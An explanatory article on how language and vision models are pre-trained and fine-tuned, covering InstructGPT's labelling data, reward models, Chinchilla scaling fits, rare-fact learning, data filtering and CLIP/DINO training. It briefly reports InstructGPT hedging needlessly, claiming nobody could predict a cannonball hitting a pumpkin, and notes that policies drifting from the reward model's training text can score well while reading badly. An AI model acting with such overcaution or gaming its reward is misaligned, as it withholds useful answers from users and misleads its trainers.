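# Pre-training on internet-scale data and the shortage of good labels for fine-tuning

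## What are pre-training and fine-tuning, and what does each need from people?

Developers build large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in two stages. In the first, pre-training, a neural network learns to predict text that people wrote for their own reasons: news stories, forum arguments, encyclopedia entries, computer code. In the second, fine-tuning, the developers train the same network further on a much smaller body of data, chosen to produce a particular behaviour such as answering a question. (For language models, many people call the whole second stage post-training.)

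Pre-training uses writing that already exists, while fine-tuning uses labels. A label is any signal that somebody makes on purpose to show a model what its developers want. People in the field disagree about whether labels have become the scarce resource, and the disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what each stage does to a model. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) and InstructGPT (2022) are useful examples because InstructGPT is GPT-3 after fine-tuning, and OpenAI published how much data went into each. Both models are old, but current ones are still trained in a recognisably similar way.

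### From raw text to a base model

A language model processes text in short chunks called tokens. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken* splits "tiktoken is great!" into six: "t", "ik", "token", "is", "great" and the exclamation mark. Common words are usually single tokens, and unusual words are split into several. OpenAI's rule of thumb is that a token is about three quarters of an English word.

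During pre-training, the network takes in a sequence of tokens and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The right answer is the token the document's author wrote next, so no person has to grade the output. If the network gave that token probability p, the training program computes a penalty of −log p, which is 0 when p is 1, about 0.7 when p is 0.5, and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. The program then changes each of the network's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it, 175 billion of them in GPT-3) slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats the process on more text.

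Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained GPT-3 this way on 300 billion tokens, or roughly 225 billion words. The largest source was Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They cut it from 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes by keeping pages that resembled collections they already trusted and removing near-duplicates. They also added books, Wikipedia and other web text, and set the proportions so that training went over Wikipedia 3.4 times but covered less than half of the filtered Common Crawl text. People made a handful of decisions about whole sources and a filtering rule, and these covered hundreds of billions of tokens.

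Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text. It answers a question only when an answer is a likely continuation. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continuing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009, much as a scraped web page might. Tülu 3 405B, a fine-tuned model, gave Bush's name and his dates in office and stopped.

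GPT-3 behaved in the same way. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, and it produced three more story assignments about other characters. That is a sensible prediction, because writing exercises often appear in lists. When they asked what a list did in a piece of code, GPT-3 wrote four multiple-choice options and no answer. The researchers chose these prompts to illustrate the behavior, and they note that GPT-3 did answer the code question about half the time. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, called predicting the next word "very different than safely and effectively doing a task the user wants to perform".

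A user can get around some of this by arranging the prompt so that the wanted answer is also the natural continuation. For example, the LAMBADA test asks for the last word of a passage, but a plain prompt doesn't indicate that the passage must end after one word, so a base model also assigns probability to longer endings. When Brown and colleagues put a few solved fill-in-the-blank examples before the question, GPT-3's accuracy rose from 76% to 86%. The model's parameters did not change, so it already had the ability, and the plain prompt had not brought all of it out.

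### Demonstrations, preferences and rewards

Fine-tuning makes the wanted behaviour the default, so that users don't need such tricks. Developers do it with three kinds of label.

A demonstration is an example of the output that the developers want. Somebody writes a good response to a prompt, and the network trains on it with the same −log p penalty as before, so only the text is different. After enough examples, the network becomes likely to continue a request with a helpful response. The network learns to imitate each demonstration token by token, but it sees only one acceptable answer and gets no information about which other answers would have been worse.

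Preference comparisons supply that information. A person looks at two or more outputs for the same prompt and says which is better, which is often much easier than writing a good one. Since nobody can sit beside the model and judge every output during training, the developers fit a second network, the reward model, to the judgements. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number r. The link between these numbers and people's choices is a formula known as the Bradley-Terry model:

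P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The formula gives even odds when the two responses have equal scores. If A scores one point higher, it has about a 73% chance of winning, and with a three-point lead, about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's choices as probable as possible, with a penalty of −log P(winner beats loser) for each pair. Only differences between scores matter, so the zero point is arbitrary. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), which applied the idea to short video clips of a program's behaviour, compares the formula to chess's Elo system, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts each player's chance of winning.

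A reward is a score for an attempt at a task. The grader that assigns it can be a person, a program that checks a sum, or another model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempt, the grader scores it, and the training program makes high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Nobody has to write out the right answer, and the score applies to the whole response, whereas imitation works one token at a time. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, the grader is the reward model, so developers can use a limited set of human comparisons to score any number of new attempts. They can leave out the reward model when a program can check the answer.

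### What InstructGPT took

Ouyang and colleagues used these labels in order. They hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations and rank outputs, and took most of the other prompts from customers who had tried earlier versions of the model.

| Stage | Training data | Amount | New work per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training (GPT-3) | Web pages, books, Wikipedia | 300 billion tokens | None |
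| Imitation | Prompts with demonstrations | 12,725 prompts | A written response |
| Reward model | Prompts with 4 to 9 ranked outputs | 33,207 prompts | A ranking |
| Reinforcement learning | Prompts alone | 31,144 prompts | None; the reward model scores |

Ranking produced many comparisons from each prompt. Ranking four outputs gives 6 pairs and ranking nine gives 36, so the 33,207 prompts yielded between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. The demonstrations were fewer and very short. Going by the average lengths in the paper's appendix, they total roughly 620,000 tokens, including those held back for checking. GPT-3 was pre-trained on nearly half a million tokens of other people's writing for every token in the demonstrations. The prompt count also slightly overstates the variety of the contractors' prompts, since the researchers built several training examples from some single instructions.

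In the last stage, the training program subtracted β × log(p_new / p_old) from each of the reward model's scores, where p_new is the probability the current model gives its response, p_old is the probability the imitation-trained model would have given it, and β sets the strength of this penalty. The penalty was needed because the reward model only estimates what the contractors liked, and a model that moves far from the kind of text the reward model was trained on can produce responses that score well but read badly. The researchers also mixed in some ordinary pre-training text, because without it the model got worse at several public tests of reading and translation.

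The contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a carefully written prompt.

There are reasons to discount this result a bit. The test prompts came from people who were already using InstructGPT models, which probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, and the judges belonged to the group whose preferences the model had been trained on. Ouyang and colleagues found similar results with prompts written for GPT-3 and with contractors who had produced none of the training data. A more important limit is that the comparison measured whether people liked the responses, so it doesn't show that the small model knew more than the large one. On a test of truthfulness, the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT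 did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size.

Fine-tuning also took far less computing than pre-training. Imitation and reinforcement learning for the largest model took about 65 petaflop/s-days (a unit of computing work), under 2% of the 3,640 used to pre-train GPT-3. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) concludes that the process mostly "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had, since so little extra training can't teach much that is new.

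The proportions have changed since then. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example because the institute released its data for every stage. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts pre-training for the 7-billion-parameter version at 5.93 trillion tokens, about twenty times GPT-3's figure, and post-training for the family at 45 billion tokens. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reused the Olmo 3 fine-tuning data, lists 2.1 million demonstrations and 150,000 preference pairs. Olmo 3 therefore has about 165 times as many demonstrations as InstructGPT, a much larger increase than in raw text, but probably fewer preference pairs.

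Two models from different organisations are too few to show a trend, and their demonstrations differ in kind. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes fine-tuning sets that include synthetic examples, meaning ones a model wrote. The stages have also started to overlap. Between pre-training and fine-tuning, Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on a further 100 billion tokens that deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning. For the 32-billion-parameter model, everything up to the finished base model took about 47 days and fine-tuning took about 9, so fine-tuning is no longer a negligible share of the time.

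### Two claims and three bottlenecks

The case for a shortage of labels rests on two claims. The first is that a model's knowledge grows with unlabelled data, so a developer can increase it by collecting more text and buying more computers. The second is that collecting more text does not also produce more of the human judgments used to steer the model's behaviour. A million extra web pages add facts and phrasing, but they don't show which of two responses a user would prefer.

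The second claim is easy to overstate, because fine-tuning can also improve a model's behavior on tasks that labellers covered little or not at all. InstructGPT followed instructions in French and answered questions about code, although more than 96% of its fine-tuning data was English and very little of it involved code. It is unclear how far this generalization extends and whether it continues as tasks get harder.

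An input is the bottleneck when more of it would improve the model most per dollar, so a small input can be the bottleneck even when a huge one isn't. Ouyang and colleagues came close to applying this test in 2022, when they argued that money spent on fine-tuning existing models was doing more good than money spent on training larger ones, at least for the tasks their customers brought. But they compared a model with no labels to a model with some, and we can't infer the value of the ten-millionth label from the value of the first few thousand.

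People who call labels the bottleneck may also mean different things. Sometimes they mean that there are too few labels of the relevant kind. In an example from the InstructGPT paper, a user asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, and InstructGPT's answer offered several theories without challenging the premise. The researchers suspected that the training set had few prompts with false premises. The solution would be to collect more of them. Adding labels of just any kind would not be enough. GPT-3 models fine-tuned on about a million examples from public collections of language tasks did slightly worse on customers' prompts than the one fine-tuned on fewer than 13,000 demonstrations.

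Labels can also be too expensive. Ouyang and colleagues had most comparisons judged by only one contractor each, citing cost, though they knew that several opinions on each would have shown where people disagree. More labels are available and would help, but their price cancels out the benefit, and a cheaper source of the same judgements would matter more than a larger budget.

The labels can also be too unreliable. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and they shared some errors. The model hedged too much. Asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome. The researchers guessed that the contractors had followed instructions to reward humility and that the reward model had learned this preference from their labels. Twice as many labels from the same people under the same instructions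 would have reinforced the hedging, so the extra money would have to go into better instructions or better judges.

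## How does predicting web text produce broad knowledge, and what does more text buy?

Suppose a page in the training data contains the sentence "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw", and treat "Warsaw" as a single token. A network with random parameters spreads its probability about evenly over its vocabulary. With 200,000 possible tokens, "Warsaw" gets a probability of 0.000005, and the penalty, −log p, is 12.2. After some training on other pages, the network has learned that a place or a date usually follows "was born in", and it might give "Warsaw" 2%, for a penalty of 3.9. Once it has learned where Curie was born, the probability might be 80% and the penalty 0.2. (The 2% and 80% are only illustrative.) The loss is the average penalty over all the tokens in a body of text.

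More than two thirds of the improvement in this example came from grammar and general knowledge about what biographies contain, before the network had learned anything about Curie. The last 3.7 points depend on knowledge about her, though a network can gain some of them by guessing. If the sentence had used her birth name, Maria Skłodowska, a large Polish city would have been a good guess. Guesses like that lower the loss on sentences about thousands of obscure people, which is probably one reason base models so readily produce plausible wrong answers.

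Predicting other text well takes other skills. To predict "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", a network has to connect the verb with "keys" and ignore "cabinet". A page of sums is easier to predict by adding than by remembering every sum, and the last chapter of a detective story is easier to predict if the network has kept track of who was where. Training applies the same loss to all of this text, so learning any pattern that improves prediction lowers it.

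The network doesn't have room to memorise all its training documents. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that a language model can store about two bits of factual knowledge per parameter. For GPT-3 that comes to about 44 gigabytes, while its filtered Common Crawl text alone took up 570 gigabytes. For the space it takes, a rule that helps predict a million pages lowers the loss far more than a memorised sentence that appears once. This explains why training favours general patterns over rote copying, but not which patterns a network will learn, and some of them are shortcuts that only look like reasoning. Developers also measure the loss on text they kept out of training, where memorised passages are little help.

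### How far the loss falls

The best-known formula for the effect of more data dates from 2022 and takes its name from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict exactly what a writer will say next. The second term is the loss added by having a finite model, and the third is the loss added by having finite data. The Chinchilla researchers trained more than 400 models on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens, fitted the constants to the results and got E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28 (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024, *Chinchilla Scaling*).

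With those constants, the data term is 410.7/D^0.28. The table shows its value for three training set sizes, both with those constants and with the ones Besiroglu and colleagues obtained when they repeated the fit (B = 2,085 and β = 0.366).

| Training tokens | Data term, 2022 constants | Data term, 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| 300 billion | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 30 trillion | 0.07 | 0.02 |

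With the 2022 constants, the first hundredfold increase in data lowers the loss by 0.66, and the second lowers it by only 0.18 despite requiring another 29.7 trillion tokens. Halving the data term takes about twelve times as much text, whatever the starting amount. A drop of 0.18 is still worth having, because it raises the probability a model gives to the right token by about 20% on (geometric) average across all kinds of text.

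A developer can also use the formula to decide how to split a fixed computing budget. Training compute grows roughly with N × D, so a larger model has to train on less text. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) sets the derivative of the loss to zero and gets the condition αA/N^α = βB/D^β. Since α and β are similar, the model term and the data term should be about equal. For GPT-3, the model term is about 0.06 and the data term is 0.25, so OpenAI would have got a lower loss for the same money by training a smaller model on more text. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes most large models of that time as severely undertrained.

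These numbers illustrate diminishing returns, but they are not a reliable forecast for a 30-trillion-token model, because only the middle row of the table lies within the range of the original experiments. The 2022 constants are also unreliable. Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed 240 of the original data points from the colours of dots in a published chart and found that the constants fitted them badly. Part of the error came from rounding β from 0.2849, which changes the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The rest came from an optimiser that had stopped too early, which the Chinchilla researchers confirmed. For a model of Chinchilla's size, the 2022 constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter, while the refit implies about 20, the ratio the researchers actually used.

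Better fitting doesn't remove the problem. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four sets of training runs from the literature and looked for other constants that fitted each set at least as well as those from the standard procedure. They then extended the curves to 300 times the largest computing budget in each set. Curves that fitted equally well gave estimates of the computing needed to reach a given loss that differed by a factor of between 14 and 146. Some of that spread came from the standard procedure missing the best fit. But on an artificial data set, the estimates from two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of about 75. It's safe to say that more text lowers the loss by ever smaller amounts, but the size of the reduction is much less certain at a scale that nobody has tried.

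### How often a fact has to appear

The loss is an average, so it can fall steadily while a model still hasn't learned most rare facts. Learning a fact that appears in three documents out of a billion barely lowers the average.

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured the effect of repetition. For each question in a trivia test, they counted the training documents that mention both its subject and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000, a gain of roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase.

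The count of matching documents is rough. When Kandpal and colleagues checked 300 of them by hand, only a third contained enough information to answer the question. Difficulty doesn't seem to explain why models do worse on rare facts, because human annotators who had the relevant text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest matching documents. In a more direct test, the researchers trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on a web collection, deleted every matching document for a sample of questions (about 30% of the collection), and trained the model again from scratch. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many matching documents but barely changed on those that had few, because the original model already did poorly on them.

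Later experiments show the same pattern, but only in models with enough capacity to benefit from the repetition. In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) used small models whose entire training set is public, so they could search all 97 million documents for the answers to test questions. Models of about 2 billion parameters were more than twice as accurate on questions whose answers appeared in more than 50 documents as on those whose answers appeared in 1 to 5. A 561-million-parameter model showed no such effect and answered almost no questions correctly, however often the answers appeared.

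Smith and colleagues put size and frequency into one formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from very broad to very obscure, and used an automated system to check whether the references existed and had the right details. The quality score, from 0 to 1, followed an S-shaped curve:

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

P is the number of parameters, S is the number of published works on the topic, and σ is the function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. (α and β here are unrelated to Chinchilla's.) P and S explained 60% of the variation among 16 models from four families. In the middle of the curve, ten times as many parameters raised the score by 0.22 to 0.24 in three of the families, while ten times as many works on the topic raised it by about 0.08. The second figure may understate the value of repetition, because a topic with more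 publications also has more facts to learn, and the number of publications only approximates what the models read.

Repetition matters partly because networks forget. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers added invented facts to the pre-training data. Each exposure slightly raised the probability the model gave the fact, but the gain decayed unless the fact appeared again. *LMEnt* (2025) likewise found that models both learned and lost facts throughout training. In controlled experiments that *Facts in Stats* reviews, models that had seen each fact in only one phrasing could not answer questions about it, even after fine-tuning on the question format. Ten people's different phrasings of a fact are therefore more useful than ten copies of one sentence, and the web is a good source of such varied phrasings.

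Doubling the training text improves accuracy on rare facts only slightly, because it at best doubles the number of times each fact appears, and accuracy rises with the logarithm of that number. Kandpal and colleagues expected only small gains from a fivefold increase. They doubted that more varied sources would help much either, because the collections they examined covered the same facts in similar proportions, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. Larger models do better, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses accuracy on obscure facts to estimate the size of models whose developers keep it secret. But when Kandpal and colleagues extended the trend for BLOOM, good accuracy on rare questions seemed to need models on the order of a quadrillion parameters. That extrapolation varied only model size, and the models were trained on far less text than current ones, so it's better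 evidence of how slowly accuracy rises with size than of any real limit.

For obscure facts, a search tool can provide much of the benefit of training on trillions more tokens, and it takes less compute. When Gu and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the accuracy of their 1.9-billion-parameter models on one set of questions rose from about 20% to about 50%. The models still used the passages somewhat better when the answer had been common in training.

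### Filtering and deduplication

Much of the web is navigation menus, spam and copies of other pages, and a model learns little from training on these. A typical cleaning pipeline extracts the text from each page's code, applies simple rules (such as dropping pages with too few ordinary words or too much repetition), removes duplicates, and then uses a small classifier to score the quality of the remaining text.

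Deduplication removes near-copies and texts with redundant content as well as identical files. In the process described in Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a technical report from June 2026, one program deletes exact copies. Another breaks documents into short overlapping runs of words and treats two documents as duplicates if their similarity is at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. A third reduces pages to their most frequent tokens to find sites that generate thousands of pages from one template. Finally, an embedding model, which turns a document into a list of numbers representing its meaning, finds independently written texts with similar content, such as student solutions to a standard programming exercise. Microsoft keeps only a few from each group of similar texts.

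Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2026), in *FLUX*, measured the effect of cleaning by training 530-million-parameter models on text from successive stages of their pipeline. The average score on a group of standard tests was 41.2 after text extraction, 42.4 after the filtering rules, 45.5 after deduplication and 48.2 after the classifier. Harsh filtering rules that reject whole documents cut one sample from 42.4 billion tokens to 23.4 billion. When the researchers deleted only the bad lines from each page, they kept 27.2 billion tokens and got a higher score.

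In the main comparison, a 3-billion-parameter model needed 39 billion tokens of FLUX text to match a model trained on 60 billion tokens from DCLM, a respected earlier pipeline. Using FLUX reduced the computing needed by 34%. The reduction would presumably be larger compared with raw web text, because DCLM is already heavily filtered.

I would be wrong to call this saving general, however, on the strength of one test by the pipeline's own developers.

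The researchers trained one of their two quality classifiers to favour documents that resemble the practice questions of nine standard tests, then used the same tests to score the models. Some of the gain may therefore come from choosing text that suits the tests. The models were also small, and the best one scored only 32% on MMLU, a four-choice exam on which random guessing gets 25%.

An advantage seen in small models can also disappear in larger ones. Microsoft AI compared two mixtures of sources, one weighted towards science and mathematics and the other towards code. In small models, the science-heavy mixture gave a lower loss on held-out scientific text. Microsoft then trained a larger model on each mixture, with 23 billion active parameters and about 20 trillion tokens. The science-heavy model led at first, but the code-heavy model overtook it partway through training and finished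 ahead on science. The researchers suspect that the reversal came from two sources that made up 11.8% of the science-heavy mixture and 0.3% of the other. Both had good material but many near-duplicates, so a small model could still learn from them after a large one had learned all it could.

### Thirty trillion tokens

Training sets have grown about a hundredfold since GPT-3.

| Model | Year | Pre-training tokens | Parameters | Tokens per parameter |
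|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 300 billion | 175 billion | 1.7 |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 1.4 trillion | 70 billion | 20 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 2025 | 5.93 trillion | 7 billion | about 850 |
| MAI-Base-1 | 2026 | 30 trillion | 35 billion active, about 1 trillion in total | about 860 per active parameter |

MAI-Base-1, the base model behind Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, is a mixture of experts, a network in which each token passes through only a small part of the whole. In its mixture-of-experts layers, a routing step picks 8 of 512 sub-networks for each token. The model therefore has two parameter counts, the total and the number active for each token. Thirty trillion tokens is only about 31 per total parameter, but far more per active parameter. The Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter came from a different kind of network, and Microsoft AI puts the efficient range for its own design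 at 100 to 200 tokens per active parameter.

Its main runs typically use 500 to 1,000 tokens per parameter, well past that range, to reduce the cost of using the model afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* stresses that the 20-to-1 rule gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. The rule ignores the compute needed to answer requests once the model is in use. A smaller network needs more training compute to reach a given loss, but it uses less compute for each answer. A company that expects heavy use can therefore have good reason to train on much more text than the rule recommends.

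Ordinary web text makes up only 14.9% of MAI-Base-1's pre-training mixture. Code accounts for 54.6%, science and engineering for 15.8% and mathematics for 5.4%, with books, journals, PDFs and other languages making up the rest. Microsoft AI had 29.2 trillion unique tokens after deduplication, which is close to the 30 trillion it used, but training did not go over the collection evenly. It went through the mathematics more than five times on average and the code about twice, while covering roughly half of the general web text and 6% of the general multilingual text. The company could have used more text of some kinds, and the kinds it valued most were the ones it had to repeat. (How much more text exists is a separate question.)

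After the main phase, Microsoft mid-trained the model on 3.55 trillion tokens from the same collection, raising the share of science and mathematics to 35% and using longer documents. Microsoft chose not to use text written by language models in either phase and tried to remove it from the collection, though no filter can guarantee that a web crawl from 2025 is free of such text.

### What the loss leaves open

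The loss measures how well the model predicts what somebody wrote, regardless of whether the writer was right. Suppose 70% of the pages that begin a certain sentence about the brain finish it with a popular myth, and 30% finish it correctly. If nothing else on the pages distinguishes the two groups, the average loss is lowest when the model gives the myth a probability of 70%. A model that gave the correct ending 100% would have a much higher loss. More text of the same kind makes the estimate of 70% more accurate, so the model still favors the myth.

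The rest of the page usually indicates what kind of source a sentence comes from. The same sentence continues differently in a medical journal than on a forum for miracle cures, and a good predictor has to be able to write both continuations. It also has to predict the words of patient and bored teachers, and of a novel's hero and villain. Pre-training on varied text therefore produces a model that can imitate many incompatible writers, and improving its predictions means improving all of these imitations. The loss doesn't specify which voice the model should use when a person asks for help.

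Developers can influence what a model learns best through their choice of sources, and this takes human judgement. Microsoft AI trained 183 small models on 61 different mixtures and found a trade-off between predicting code and predicting web pages. No mixture was best at both, so the company had to decide how much each mattered. It gave coding half the weight in its overall measure and general knowledge a tenth. It also paid outside suppliers for worked solutions to advanced mathematics and science problems, and used the model's loss on them to help choose the mixture. Even pre-training therefore depends on a little material that people made on purpose, although here it was used to select the training text and wasn't part of it.

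But choosing sources is an imprecise way to control behaviour, because extra text adds knowledge without showing the model how to respond to a request. Microsoft AI says that pre-training and mid-training give its model broad knowledge but "do not specify how the model should behave". It used reinforcement learning for that.

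## What do models learn from web images and video?

Many pictures on web pages come with a caption or a line of alternative text, which websites include for blind readers and search engines. Computer-vision researchers used to pay people to label pictures, and this text gives them labels for free.

Until about 2021, most image-recognition systems learned from collections such as ImageNet, in which people had sorted over a million photographs into 1,000 categories. A network trained that way can only choose among those categories, and adding another means finding and labelling more photographs. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned instead from 400 million web images and their accompanying text.

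### Matching pictures with captions

CLIP has two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for text. Training adjusts both so that an image and its caption get similar lists.

Suppose a training batch has three photographs, of a bicycle, a dog and a wolf, each with its caption. Partway through training, the similarity scores might look like this (the numbers are invented):

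| | Bicycle caption | Dog caption | Wolf caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle photo | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Dog photo | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Wolf photo | 0 | 2 | 3 |

The training program turns each row into probabilities. For the wolf photo, the probability of the right caption is e³ / (e⁰ + e² + e³), or 0.71, and the penalty is −log p, as in text pre-training, which comes to 0.35. The program then works down each column in the same way, picking a photo for each caption. The loss is the average of all these penalties:

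L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ log(e^s(i,i) / Σⱼ e^s(i,j)) + log(e^s(i,i) / Σⱼ e^s(j,i)) ]

N is the number of pairs and s(i,j) is the score for image i with caption j. In this batch, the rows give penalties of 0.07, 0.24 and 0.35, the columns give 0.07, 0.41 and 0.17, and the loss is 0.22. Random guessing would give a loss of log 3, or 1.10. Most of the remaining loss comes from the dog and the wolf, so the next adjustment will mainly push those two apart.

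Nobody has to supply wrong answers, because the other captions in the batch do that job. With three pairs the task is easy, but real batches are much larger. The open-source replication described below used 86,000 to 88,000 pairs at a time. A batch that size contains a lot of dogs, and the networks can only match them by picking up on breed, setting, and whatever else people mention in captions. (The method isn't perfect. If two people both wrote "my dog", the loss penalises a match that is actually fine.)

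After training, CLIP can sort images into categories for which it has had no labelled examples. A user writes a short caption for each category, such as "a photo of a wolf", and CLIP picks the caption whose numbers are closest to the image's. *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) reports that this raised the best ImageNet accuracy without labelled examples from 12% to 76%. For this task, people had to supply only the category names and the caption wording around them.

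ImageNet results somewhat overstate how well the method works, since the dataset mostly contains the kinds of objects that people photograph and write about. The same CLIP model averaged 56% across a broader collection of 35 datasets. Models trained on captions learn about what people choose to mention, and few people mention details such as the number of chairs in a holiday photo.

### From 80 million pairs to 100 billion

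OpenAI kept its 400 million image-text pairs private. Cherti and colleagues used a public collection from LAION, a non-profit organisation, and trained models of several sizes on 80 million, 400 million and about 2.3 billion pairs. They also varied the length of training from 3 billion to 34 billion examples, which meant repeating the smaller sets many times.

The error rate followed a power law in training compute C:

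error = β × C^α

On ImageNet, α was −0.11 for the LAION models and −0.16 for OpenAI's, so ten times the compute removed about 22% and 31% of their errors, respectively. The LAION models gained more from compute at finding the picture that matches a given caption. Ten times the compute removed about 17% of their errors on this task, compared with 11% for OpenAI's. The exponents for OpenAI's models are rough because they were fitted to few models, but a direct comparison gave results in the same direction. Of two models with identical architecture, the one trained on LAION's collection scored 75.2% on ImageNet and 71% on finding pictures, while the one trained on OpenAI's scored 75.5% and 61%. LAION's collection gave no advantage on ImageNet despite having almost six times as many pairs.

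Cherti and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the contents of the two collections, because the network designs were the same and changing the batch size had little effect.

More data helped only when training lasted long enough to use it. The smaller models got no better, and sometimes got worse, when the dataset grew from 400 million pairs to 2.3 billion but training stopped after 3 or 13 billion examples. At 34 billion examples, the larger dataset gave clearly better results. One of the larger models gained almost nothing from longer training on 400 million pairs, but improved with the larger dataset.

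Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, extended the range to 100 billion pairs. The group, at Google, trained a later variant of CLIP on 1 billion, 10 billion and 100 billion pairs. Each model got the same compute and processed 100 billion examples in total, so the smallest set was repeated a hundred times and the largest not at all. The study therefore measures the value of fresh pairs over repeated ones. These are the results for the largest model:

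| Test | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet categories, no labelled examples | 70.4% | 74.4% | 75.1% |
| Finding the photo for a caption (Flickr30k) | 65.7% | 71.5% | 72.0% |
| Recognising landmarks from 84 countries | 51.9% | 59.9% | 61.2% |
| Locating photos of household items (Dollar Street), 10 examples per place | 35.4% | 40.9% | 46.3% |

The last tenfold increase in data made no statistically significant difference (p = 0.9) on standard tests such as ImageNet, which mostly reflect Western life, but it significantly improved results on tests of cultural diversity (p = 0.002). Most of that improvement came from guessing where a photo was taken, with a much smaller gain in recognising objects from around the world. Less common languages also gained more than common ones, and the difference was larger in bigger models. Telugu, which has tens of millions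 of speakers but accounts for less than 0.04% of the web, benefited a lot.

This resembles the pattern for rare facts in text, where accuracy depends on how many documents mention the fact. A billion pairs already contain plenty of bicycles but very few Igorot dances (one of the paper's examples). A random sample a hundred times larger has a hundred times as many of these dances.

More data didn't reduce the models' gender bias. Asked to match random ImageNet pictures with either "Male" or "Female", they picked "Male" about 85% of the time at every data size, and they still associated gender with occupation. The researchers also found no consistent gain from the extra data when they built the image networks into a model that writes text about pictures. They say performance became more equal across groups, but the largest model's gap between the poorest and richest homes was 32 points with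 both 1 billion and 100 billion pairs. With 100 billion, it recognised 34% of household objects from the poorest group of homes and 66% from the richest.

Wang and colleagues used CLIP to select the 5 billion English pairs whose images and texts matched best, which is a common way to clean such data. This filtering improved results on Western tests but worsened them on tests of cultural diversity. Repeating data from less common languages was a simple way to get some of the benefit of scale. Seven languages together made up 0.5% of the training mixture, and when the group raised each of them to 1%, results in those languages improved, with slight losses elsewhere.

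### Learning from images alone

Captions leave out most of what is in a picture, and billions of images have none. Meta's DINO family of models learns without them. The training program makes two altered versions of an image, for instance by cropping different parts, and trains a network so that its output for one version matches a second network's output for the other. The second network's weights are a slow-moving average of the first's. A crop of a dog's ear and a crop of its tail share few pixels, so the outputs can match only if they capture something about the whole animal.

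DINOv2 (2023) learned from 142 million images. DINOv3, which Meta released in August 2025, has about 7 billion parameters and learned from about 1.7 billion images. Its training loss has a new term to stop the network's descriptions of small image regions from getting worse during long training runs, which had been a problem at larger scales.

To compare such models, researchers usually freeze the network and train a small classifier on its outputs with labelled images. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) reports that DINOv2, which was trained without captions, scored 86.1% on ImageNet this way, while SigLIP 2, a strong caption-trained model, scored 88.0%. The models had different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of captions, but it shows that a network can learn most of what it needs to tell objects apart without text.

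DINOv2 learns from images without captions, so it doesn't learn the words for what they show. It can represent two photos of wolves as similar and a photo of a dog as slightly less so, but it can't identify the wolves as wolves until someone provides labelled examples. CLIP could name them because its training captions connected pictures with language. Removing captions from pre-training therefore means that some labels are needed again at the end, though far fewer than before.

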